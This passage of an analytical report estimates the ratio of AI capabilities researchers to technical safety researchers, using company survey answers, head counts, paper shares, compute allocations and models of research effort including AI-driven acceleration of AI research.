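The most direct attempt to get staff numbers is a survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers are publicly worried about advanced AI. This may affect the grades, but the companies supplied the survey answers themselves.

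The institute asked each company to list its teams that focus mainly on technical safety research, describe what they do and give the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers. It asked companies to count each person once, in their main team, and to separate immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, from longer-term research, such as interpretability. This is close to the information needed to count safety researchers, but the institute didn't ask for the total number of technical staff, so even a full answer would not have given the safety share.

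Only one company, the Chinese developer Z.ai, gave a number. It reported a Safety Center with "10+" technical FTEs working on product safety. Some of that work is probably operations rather than research.

OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including mechanistic interpretability, dangerous capability evaluations and a group working on scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims). Anthropic named alignment science, interpretability, its Frontier Red Team and safeguards, and said there were other areas. Meta named a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security. None of the three gave team sizes, and Google DeepMind left the question blank. OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered other survey questions in detail, so they were probably unwilling to share the numbers rather than short of time.

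Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. xAI could have a team that outsiders don't know about, but the finding fits Mentat's figure of two or three people. The institute says Alibaba splits its safety work between the team that develops its Qwen models and the company's security team, but gives no numbers.

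The institute's grades for existential safety also cannot substitute for staff numbers, because they combine the companies' technical research with their strategy, internal monitoring and support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+, and Google DeepMind a D. A company could improve its grade by publishing a better plan without hiring anyone.

Even the list of teams went out of date quickly. In its answer, OpenAI named Johannes Heidecke as the leader of Safety Systems. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Heidecke was leaving in the month the index came out, and that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. Staff numbers can change just as fast. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, cited a former researcher who said nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial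 general intelligence had left.

The merger also makes OpenAI's safety staff harder to count in future. With safety and capabilities researchers reporting to the same executive, an outsider has to find out what each team or project is for, rather than just how many people work in a safety department. Companies publish even less about the purpose of each team than about the size of their departments.

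### Why the results disagree

The table compares the evidence for the six companies with some information about their safety teams. The ranges for Anthropic and Google DeepMind come from dividing the 170 people left over in Olson's tally, using McAleese's figures as minimums.

| Company | Safety staff, as tallied by outsiders | Safety share of publications | Answer to the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
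| OpenAI | 15 (McAleese) or about 200 (Mentat) | Rising | Eight subteams and projects, no sizes |
| Anthropic | 40 (McAleese), or 40 to 140 by subtraction | Falling, to about OpenAI's level | Four areas "and more", no sizes |
| Google DeepMind | 30 (McAleese), or 30 to 130 by subtraction | Lower than the other two, rising slightly | Question left blank |
| xAI | 2 or 3 (Mentat) | Not covered | No response |
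| Meta | Not in Olson's tally | Not covered | Two teams, no sizes |
| Z.ai | Not in Olson's tally | Not covered | One team, 10+ technical FTEs |

The two figures for OpenAI, 15 and 200, differ the most. McAleese published his six months before Olson's column, but at 26% growth a year, 15 people would have become only 17 in that time. Most of the difference must come from whom each figure includes. McAleese included only full-time technical safety teams, whereas a count of 200 probably includes many people who make OpenAI's products safer for current users. For example, OpenAI says in its survey answers that its standard pre-launch tests now cover how its models respond to users at risk of self-harm.

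McAleese's figure of 15 is still too low, because it would leave fewer than two people for each of the eight subteams and projects that OpenAI listed. If each had 5 to 10 people, the total would be 40 to 80. These team sizes are a guess, and some projects may share staff, but 40 to 80 is a more believable count of OpenAI's technical safety researchers than either 15 or 200.

The publication results count papers rather than staff, so they can't be used to tell which tally is right. OpenAI's rising share could mean that it hired more safety researchers or that its existing ones published more, and there is no series of staff counts to compare it with. Publications are more useful for showing which topics a company works on and for spotting changes worth asking the company about.

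We can combine the tallies and the survey answers into a rough estimate of technical safety researchers at companies:

- 60 at OpenAI, the middle of the 40 to 80 range
- 120 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, halfway between McAleese's 70 and the 170 left over from Olson's tally
- 20 at all other companies, which is little more than a guess, since Z.ai was the only one to state a number

This adds up to 200, the same as the middle estimate for companies in the worldwide count. The agreement only weakly supports that estimate, because McAleese's list and Olson's column influenced both figures.

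The high estimate of 300, which came from the number of seats on a large airliner, needs to change because Olson's reported count is 373. If all 373 were technical safety researchers, the upper end of the worldwide range would rise from about 2,230 to 2,300. The change is small because the number of researchers outside any listed organisation is much more uncertain.

About 180 technical safety researchers would be 1.6% of the 11,000 employees at the four companies in Olson's tally. The share would be 0.8% with McAleese's figures plus two or three people for xAI, and 3.4% with Olson's full count. These are shares of all employees, so the safety share of research staff must be higher.

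## Counting capabilities researchers and working out the ratio

People have defined the capabilities workforce in three ways. The broadest definition includes everyone in the world who researches machine learning, the study of systems that learn from data. Others count all staff at the frontier companies, or only the researchers and engineers who build the models. With about 1,500 technical safety FTEs, the ratio of capabilities to safety workers ranges from 3:1 to about 230:1 across these definitions.

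### Everyone who researches machine learning

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) compared "plausibly 100,000" capabilities researchers with 300 alignment researchers, a ratio of about 300:1. His figure of 300 was close to other counts from that time, such as the 312 technical FTEs that 80,000 Hours had just estimated. The 100,000 was a much rougher guess. He supported it by saying that 30,000 people had attended ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, so the other 70,000 rested on his judgement. Conference attendees also include students, recruiters and safety researchers.

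Nobody seems to keep a current world count of machine-learning researchers, but conference papers give a minimum. The 954 safety papers accepted at three leading conferences in 2026 made up 8.3% of the total, so the conferences accepted about 11,500 papers (954 ÷ 0.083). If the average paper has five authors, and the average author appears on 1.5 to 2 of the papers, then 29,000 to 38,000 people wrote them. Both averages are guesses. The total number of researchers must be higher, since many had no paper accepted that year or publish elsewhere.

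Another way is to update Aschenbrenner's figure of 100,000 researchers in 2023. The same conferences accepted about 3,000 papers in 2019, so their output has grown by about 21% a year. If the number of researchers grew at that rate, there would be about 195,000 now. A commenter on McAleese's 2025 post wrote that the number of machine-learning papers doubles roughly every two years, which would give about 340,000 researchers. That figure is probably too high, because the number of papers can also rise when each researcher writes more.

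The worldwide group is useful for questions about the whole field, such as what fraction of people with the relevant skills work on safety, or how many people a fellowship could recruit from. It is a poor guide to the race to build more powerful models, because most of these people never work on such models. The 100,000 include people who train networks to read X-rays and mathematicians who prove theorems about why training works.

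### Everyone employed by frontier companies

Company staff are easier to count, and the best figure is Anthropic's, at 5,300 employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gets this number from the company's registration filing, which a company must submit before selling shares to the public. The figures for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from press reports.

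| Company | Earlier count | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 940, end of 2024 | About 5,300, 30 September 2026 |
| OpenAI | More than 3,000, November 2025 | Roughly 4,500, July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 2,500, early 2023 | About 5,600, September 2025 |

Anthropic's filing also lowers an earlier estimate of the company's safety share. If the company grew steadily between the two dates, it had about 3,100 employees in March 2026, roughly twice the 1,500 that Intelligibberish gave. With 40 to 140 safety staff, the share would have been 1.3% to 4.5%, not 2.7% to 9.3%.

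OpenAI's count is less certain. Palazzolo and Muppidi (2025) gave a figure of more than 3,000 employees in *OpenAI*, a chart of the company's leaders. Four months later, Fortune (2026) repeated a Financial Times report of about 4,500. Palazzolo (2026) still gave roughly 4,500 in the chart's July update. Either hiring had stalled, which seems unlikely given OpenAI's plan to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, or nobody outside the company had a newer number. Epoch AI, which collects data on the AI industry, warns that a staff count may have been obtained months before it was reported.

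The same thing may have happened with Google DeepMind. The Information's *Google DeepMind* (2025) put the staff at around 5,600 in March 2025, and Woo (2025) gave the same figure in the September update. According to FutureSearch, which produces forecasts, the company's British accounts for 2019 to 2024 give no average number of employees because other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, formally employ the staff.

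Commercial trackers can fill such gaps, but they can be badly wrong. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026) gives 4,013 people in March 2026, well below the press figure from a year before. Revelio's OpenAI count, by contrast, seems too high. *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* (2026) gives 10,021 in June 2026, more than twice what the press reported a month later, and lists OpenAI as a financial services company.

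Even correct head counts wouldn't be quite comparable across companies. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of staff, revenue and computing costs, notes that OpenAI employs many people in support roles whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. Google also has people who work on AI outside its main AI division. Companies also differ in what they outsource, so one company's employee may do the same job as another's contractor.

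Reasonable figures for December 2026 are 5,300 for Anthropic, 4,500 to 8,000 for OpenAI and 4,000 to 5,600 for Google DeepMind, which total 13,800 to 18,900.

A company's total head count is useful for checking its claims about its priorities, because it is often the only staff number the company discloses. But it overstates the number of capabilities researchers, and the error increases as companies grow, because they are now hiring salespeople faster than researchers.

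### The people who build the models

The most direct count of research and engineering staff comes from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where skilled people work. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Zeki had found 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at 10 companies in August 2026. The count includes research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and members of technical staff, but not managers, interns, or customer-facing or non-technical staff.

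Zeki's count of 20,900 is larger than the whole staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind because it covers seven more companies. Zeki works from public information, so it may miss people. The count may also include too many people, because a "member of technical staff" can be an engineer who works on billing. Zeki doesn't separate out safety researchers.

The alternative is to start with a company's total staff and subtract everyone who isn't a capabilities researcher. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to publish a breakdown of its staff by function, so outsiders have used job postings. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson 2026), written for Epoch AI, sorted the roles that several companies had open in early March 2026.

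| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Of which helping customers adopt AI | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

If current staff were divided the same way as the postings, Anthropic would have about 640 researchers (12% of 5,300) and OpenAI about 315 (7% of 4,500), or about 950 in total. Subtracting only the sales roles would leave about 6,900 people at the two companies. The number of people who build models there lies between these figures, because the lower one leaves out all the engineers who keep the training runs going and the higher one includes accountants, recruiters and product engineers.

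Job postings are weak evidence about current staff. Denain and Hutcheson acknowledge that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one listing for a research engineer can lead to ten hires or none. Some research hiring may not appear in postings. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter's analysis of postings, found only 7 research openings at OpenAI across 10 named research teams. It considered three explanations: the teams were full, they hired privately, or the company had moved on from research to shipping products. The newsletter favoured the last because OpenAI had 31 openings in product engineering, but those openings are just as compatible with the other two explanations.

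The bigger problem is that job postings describe the people a company wants next, and these companies used to hire a larger proportion of researchers. If half of Anthropic's 940 employees at the end of 2024 were researchers, and 12% of the 4,360 people it has added since are, it has about 990 researchers, or 19% of its staff. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* puts OpenAI at 770 employees in late 2023. If half of them were researchers, and 7% of the 3,730 people added later are, OpenAI has about 650 researchers, or 14% of its staff.

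Google DeepMind needs a separate guess because Google's existing sales organisation sells its models, so researchers probably make up a larger share of DeepMind's staff. If the share is half, DeepMind has about 2,800 researchers, and the three companies together have about 4,400. This estimate depends heavily on the one-half assumption, which no data supports, but it shows roughly how small the group becomes when it includes only researchers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, and using the whole series instead of the single snapshot from March could give a better figure for recent hires.

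The people who build the models are the right group to count for most arguments about the balance between safety and capabilities, because they make models more powerful and many of them could do safety research instead.

### How far the ratio moves

The table shows the size of each group divided first by the 1,500 technical safety FTEs worldwide and then, where possible, by the number of safety researchers at the same companies. There are about 180 safety researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and about 200 at all companies combined. All the larger groups include some safety researchers, but removing them would lower each ratio by at most 1.

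| Group on the capabilities side | People | Per safety researcher worldwide | Per safety researcher at the same companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers worldwide | 100,000 to 340,000 | 67 to 227 | – |
| Authors at three leading conferences | 29,000 to 38,000 | 19 to 25 | – |
| All staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 13,800 to 18,900 | 9 to 13 | 77 to 105 |
| Researchers and engineers at 10 companies | 20,900 | 14 | 105 |
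| Researchers only, at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 4,400 | 3 | 24 |

Much of the fall from Aschenbrenner's 300:1 ratio comes from a better count of safety researchers. Dividing his estimate of 100,000 capabilities researchers by the newer count of 1,500 safety researchers gives 67:1. Some of that drop reflects real growth in the number of safety researchers since 2023, but the 1,500 also includes several hundred academics whom the older counts largely missed.

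Dividing the 20,900 capabilities staff at just ten companies by the 1,500 safety researchers worldwide, including those at universities and in governments, gives a ratio of 14:1. This makes the two groups look much closer in size than they are, because it leaves out every capabilities researcher at a university or a start-up.

The comparison within companies avoids this, and about 100:1 is the best single figure for researchers and engineers at frontier companies, though it is still very uncertain. The ratio would be 190:1 using the low estimate of 110 safety researchers at companies, and 56:1 using all 373 people in Olson's tally. Those safety researchers may also not work at Zeki's ten companies, although most are probably at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

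The 24:1 ratio for researchers alone is probably too low. The capabilities count leaves out engineers, while the safety count includes research engineers, who do much of the work on interpretability and evaluations. A fair comparison would need to count the same job titles on both sides, and no company publishes those counts.

### Checking the ratio against published papers

Safety's share of papers gives a partly independent check on the worldwide ratio. Safety papers made up 8.3% of accepted papers in 2026, or one for every 11 other papers. This count includes papers on topics only loosely related to serious harm. If we count the 150 papers with a link to a known safety organisation and only a quarter of the other 804, safety's share falls to 3.1% and the ratio rises to 32:1. Counting three quarters of the 804 gives a ratio of 14:1.

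This is closer to the ratio for conference authors (19 to 25) than to the ratio for Aschenbrenner's 100,000. But the agreement with the author count is only weak evidence, because that count started from the same 11,500 papers and the estimate of safety researchers outside listed organisations came from the same 804.

ETO counts roughly 56,000 safety articles, more than the total number of papers the three conferences accepted on all subjects between 2019 and 2026. Any share calculated from ETO's figure therefore has to use ETO's own count of AI articles as the denominator.

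Secrecy about capabilities work probably makes safety's share of papers too high, as it does for the companies' own publications. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest systems. Nolan reports that in 2025 Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers it considered strategically sensitive.

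The paper share is therefore a reasonable check for academic research, where most safety and capabilities researchers publish, but it can't confirm or refute the ratio of about 100:1 inside companies.

### Growth

The commenter who mentioned the doubling of papers estimated that the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40% a year, faster than McAleese's 21% for safety. They cited OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and said Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled. OpenAI's growth works out at 78% a year, and a doubling of papers every two years works out at 41%, so the 30 to 40% was a judgement about the whole field rather than a calculation.

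Other sources give almost any rate one might want:

- 23% a year since 2022 for research and engineering hiring across the sector, according to Zeki
- 27% a year for research and engineering staff at Google DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, also from Zeki
- at least 100% a year for all employees at some frontier companies, according to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*
- about 60% a year for the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind since early 2023, which went from about 3,000 to 15,400

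To see what these rates do to a ratio, let *R* be the ratio today, *c* the yearly growth of capabilities research and *s* the yearly growth of safety research. After *n* years the ratio is

*R* × ((1 + *c*) ÷ (1 + *s*))ⁿ.

The next table shows what a starting ratio of 100:1 would become after five years. The first two growth rates for safety are those of the listed organisations. The 40% rate is hypothetical, in case research elsewhere is growing much faster.

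| Capabilities growth per year | Safety grows 21% | Safety grows 26% | Safety grows 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 109 | 89 | 52 |
| 30% | 143 | 117 | 69 |
| 40% | 207 | 169 | 100 |
| 60% | 404 | 330 | 195 |

Over five years, the ratio changes little if the two growth rates differ by a few percentage points, but a great deal if they differ by twenty or more. It could halve or quadruple, depending on which pair of rates we choose. Every rate except the 40% for safety has some evidence behind it, so a projection mostly reflects the choice of sources.

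The comparison between 21% and 30 to 40% is weak because the two rates measure different things. McAleese calculated the 21% as if every organisation had always had its present size, while the capabilities rate comes partly from companies' actual head counts and partly from papers. Applied to OpenAI, McAleese's method would give the company 4,500 employees since 2015 and a growth rate of zero.

Company head counts can also rise without any increase in capabilities research. Some of the new staff work in sales. Google DeepMind's rise from 2,500 to 5,600 includes people who were already doing similar work at Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, before the two merged. Hiring from another company also raises a head count without enlarging the field. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according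 to Zeki. Applying the growth rate of the two most successful companies to the whole field counts such hires as new to the field.

Zeki's 23% describes growth in hiring, while its figures for single companies describe head count. A company with 100 researchers that hires 50 a year and loses none has no growth in hiring, but its head count rises by 50% in the first year and 33% in the second. So the 23% and the 21% for safety don't show that the two fields are growing at about the same rate.

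Counting conference papers measures both groups the same way, and it shows the opposite trend. Safety papers grew from 9 in 2019 to 954 in 2026, or about 95% a year, while all papers grew by about 21% a year. The number of other papers per safety paper fell from about 330 to 11. The growth rate for safety papers is a poor basis for projections because it starts from only nine papers and, if it continued, safety papers would outnumber all others within about five years.

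Both trends could be real. Safety research may be catching up in universities while falling behind at the companies that build the most powerful models. To check this, someone would have to count safety researchers and other technical staff at the same companies on two dates, using the same job titles each time. Zeki's data could probably supply the total for each date, but someone would have to identify the safety researchers by hand from their publications and profiles.

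## Turning head counts into research effort

A company with 100 times as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers doesn't make 100 times as much progress on capabilities, because each additional person adds less to the same problem, experiments need computing power, and AI systems now do part of the work. Correcting for these factors turns a ratio of people into a rough ratio of research effort.

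### Diminishing returns to people

When more people work on one problem, some of them repeat what others have done, and latecomers have to make do with less promising ideas. The economist Charles Jones built this into a model of economic growth in the 1990s. In its simplest form,

progress per year = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *L*^*λ*.

Here *L* is the number of researchers, *A* is what the field already knows and *θ* is a constant. The power *φ* depends on whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The power *λ* is at most 1, and *L*^*λ* is the effective research effort. If *λ* is 0.5, 100 times the people gives 10 times the effort, because 100^0.5 = 10, and head count growth of 21% a year raises effort by only 10% a year.

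The table applies different powers to the low, middle and high estimates of the ratio inside frontier companies.

| Ratio of people | *λ* = 0.3 | *λ* = 0.5 | *λ* = 0.75 | *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56:1 | 3:1 | 7:1 | 20:1 | 56:1 |
| 100:1 | 4:1 | 10:1 | 32:1 | 100:1 |
| 190:1 | 5:1 | 14:1 | 51:1 | 190:1 |

At *λ* = 0.5, the research effort ratio only doubles between the lowest head count ratio and the highest, but at a head count ratio of 100:1, raising *λ* from 0.3 to 0.75 multiplies it by eight. Nobody seems to have measured *λ* for either field. It is hard to measure in any field, because if progress slows while the number of researchers rises, the cause could be duplicated work, harder remaining problems, or both.

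The power may also differ between the two fields. Capabilities researchers work at competing companies that keep their methods secret, so they probably duplicate a lot of work. Safety researchers publish more and are spread more thinly, but they find it harder to tell which ideas have worked, so they may waste more effort. With 20,900 capabilities researchers and 200 safety researchers, a power of 0.5 for both gives a ratio of 10:1. Raising the power to 0.75 for safety alone lowers the ratio to about 3:1, while raising it for capabilities alone gives about 120:1, which is higher than the ratio of people. These last two figures also assume that one researcher working alone would achieve as much in either field.

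Research effort also depends on how people are divided among problems. At a power of 0.5, 100 people working on one problem produce 10 units of effort, but four groups of 25 working on separate problems produce 5 each, or 20 in total. Capabilities research covers many separate problems, from cheaper training to better coding, so applying the power to the whole workforce probably underestimates its effort.

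Even a correct ratio of effort would not measure relative progress, because the two fields can have different values of *θ*, *A* and *φ*, and safety progress has no agreed unit. The formula is more useful for judging what one more person would add. If the power is 0.5 in both fields and capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers 100 to 1, an extra researcher adds ten times as much effort to safety as to capabilities.

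A power of 0.5 on head count could already include the effect of adding people without adding equipment, so a separate correction for compute could count the same shortage twice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates thinking from the other inputs to research and gives it a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of research spending. It then raises the combined inputs to the power *λ*. If *λ* were 0.7, the power on people alone would be 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5.

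### How much compute safety teams get

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far smarter than people. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to that. His half-dozen sources said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team, by then about 25 people, in May 2024.

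The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because the 20% was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Spread evenly over four years, it came to 5% of that compute per year. If OpenAI's total compute had doubled every year, that yearly amount would have been about 0.6% of the total after three years. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, so OpenAI could have given the team 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. OpenAI later described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general rather than to this team.

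According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker found that the team got about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. The team's 25 members were about 3% of the 770 people OpenAI employed in late 2023, so its share of compute seems to have been lower than its share of all staff.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives the best current figures. Safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Everything else used about 16 times as much (94 ÷ 6). The figure covers one week at one company and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work. It is also a share of research compute, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's pledge, which covered all the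 compute OpenAI had secured.

The head counts are too uncertain to show whether Anthropic's safety researchers have less compute than their colleagues. The company has between 40 and 140 safety staff and, on the rough estimate from job postings, about 990 researchers. Safety researchers would then make up 4% to 14% of the research staff, and each would have between 0.4 and 1.5 times the average researcher's compute.

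Compute shares may eventually measure research effort better than head counts do. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures. But the figures will cover little of the work done by the roughly 1,300 technical safety FTEs outside companies, most of whom can't use a company's research compute.

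### Whether people can make up for missing compute

A shortage of compute matters less if researchers can compensate for it, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully or testing ideas on small models. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs uses *σ*% more compute per person. People and compute are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case more of one is of limited use without more of the other. If *σ* is 0, extra people add nothing without extra compute.

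The usual formula for combining compute *K* and labour *L* is

*F* = (*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

and *γ* is the weight on compute.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, to test whether companies used more compute per employee when compute became cheaper relative to wages.

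They then tried a second version that replaced compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. The two versions gave opposite answers. The last column of the table shows how much research effort would rise with ten times as many people and the same compute (or the same number of experiments, in the second version), if both inputs had equal weight.

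| Version | Estimate of *σ* | Standard error | Effort with ten times the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, all years | 2.58 | 0.34 | 4.6 times |
| Compute, 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 0.67 | 3.9 times |
| Compute, with prices calculated differently | 0.89 | 0.10 | 2.9 times |
| Large experiments, all years | −0.10 | 0.18 | No increase |

A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, so the last estimate is best read as zero. The versions disagree because compute became much cheaper while the largest AI models became much bigger. Companies responded to the lower price by buying far more compute per employee, which makes compute and employees look like substitutes. But the cost of one large experiment rose faster than wages, and companies kept paying for large experiments, which makes people and experiments look like complements.

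Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as giving similar results, but one check lowers the elasticity in the first version from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the finding from substitutes to complements. This matters less than it seems to, because with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.89, the ceiling on what people can achieve with fixed compute is roughly 300 times the starting effort. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would be only twice the starting effort.

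The second version has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments therefore never changes in their data, and the estimate in effect depends only on changes in staff numbers. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research.

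Two newer papers, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), also say that a lack of compute for experiments could hold back AI research. Both cite Whitfill and Wu for this, so they don't provide independent support.

The elasticity *σ* probably varies between safety research projects. Someone who proves theorems or studies a small model can do a lot with little compute. A team that wants to know whether a training method still works on the largest models can't replace the experiment with more thinking. Applying one value of *σ* to the whole field would be a mistake, even if there were a good estimate for capabilities research.

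### How much AI speeds up research

AI systems now write code, run experiments and analyse results in both fields, so a head count leaves out part of the labour. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 of its employees, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

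Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

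Progress that is twice as fast doesn't mean that each researcher is twice as productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If compute stayed fixed, labour would have to grow by a factor of 3.5 to double progress, because 3.5^0.55 ≈ 2. Tadepalli objects to METR's 80% because compute probably didn't stay fixed. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. He therefore puts AI's direct share of the acceleration below half.

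Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This doesn't answer Tadepalli's argument, which is about compute for experiments. He seems right that METR's 80% should not be read as the effect of AI labour alone, though the exact split depends on redacted data.

METR's findings also count somewhat against an elasticity of substitution near zero, though they don't rule it out. If people and experiments were perfect complements, AI labour couldn't have sped up progress much unless Anthropic also ran more experiments. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

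### Will AI labour narrow the gap or widen it?

METR measured progress on capabilities, but nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for safety. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it was unclear whether AI raised productivity by different amounts in safety teams and other teams.

One reason to expect a wider gap is that safety is harder to measure. An AI agent can try thousands of ways to make a model faster and keep the ones that work. It can't do the same for honesty if the model might have learned to hide its lies. Suppose AI makes 70% of a capabilities researcher's work ten times as fast, but only 40% of a safety researcher's. The capabilities researcher gets 2.7 times as much done (1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.07)) and the safety researcher 1.6 times (1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04)). The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how work that AI can't speed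 up limits the gain.

The gap could narrow if AI labour can replace scarce people, because safety, as the smaller field, would have more to gain. AI systems already help researchers generate test data and find patterns across experiments, and Chan and colleagues expect them to speed up the development of tools for overseeing other AI systems. They also note that automating routine work could leave people more time for oversight, though a company could instead use that time to advance capabilities.

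AI labour's effect on the ratio depends on whether it multiplies the work of existing researchers or adds to it. If every researcher becomes three times as productive, the ratio stays the same. If a company adds the equivalent of 1,000 researchers to both capabilities and safety, 20,900 against 200 becomes 21,900 against 1,200, and the ratio falls from about 100:1 to 18:1. But AI labour needs compute, and companies have little commercial reason to divide compute equally between the two. As AI does more of the research, each side's share of compute will matter more and its share of staff less. This could leave researchers at universities and nonprofits further behind, even if safety teams inside companies keep up.

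Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools, while others expect full automation and a rapid rise in capabilities. METR's findings are evidence against the first view for capabilities research at Anthropic, but they don't settle how the gap between safety and capabilities effort will change. Under current incentives, the gap seems somewhat more likely to widen, mainly because the companies decide how to allocate compute. A company could reverse this by reserving a large share of its compute for safety.

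### Combining the corrections

Greenblatt's model can combine the three corrections if we add a multiplier *m* for AI's help and the power *λ* for duplicated work:

effort = ((*m* × people)^0.55 × compute^0.45)^*λ*.

This estimate assumes that the capabilities side has 100 times as many people as the safety side and, based on Anthropic's July figure, 16 times as much compute. If AI helps both sides equally and *λ* is 1, the ratio of capabilities effort to safety effort is 100^0.55 × 16^0.45 ≈ 44. The table varies the assumptions about AI's help and *λ*.

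| AI's help to each researcher | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 0.75 | *λ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much for safety | 30:1 | 13:1 | 5:1 |
| Equal | 44:1 | 17:1 | 7:1 |
| Twice as much for capabilities | 64:1 | 23:1 | 8:1 |

These figures are only illustrative, because the ratio of people covers ten companies, the compute figure covers one, and the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. If AI systems end up doing most of the research, the amount they help could also differ between the fields by much more than a factor of two.

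Companies could replace some of the guesses with data. They already know how they divide their compute. Chan and colleagues recommend that they also compare AI's effect on safety and capabilities work, using staff surveys and tests of AI systems on research tasks. Surveys that ask only about speed can overstate the benefit, because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. Even good data from these sources would leave *λ* unknown, and *λ* changes the results in the table more than AI's help does.

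## Comparing pay

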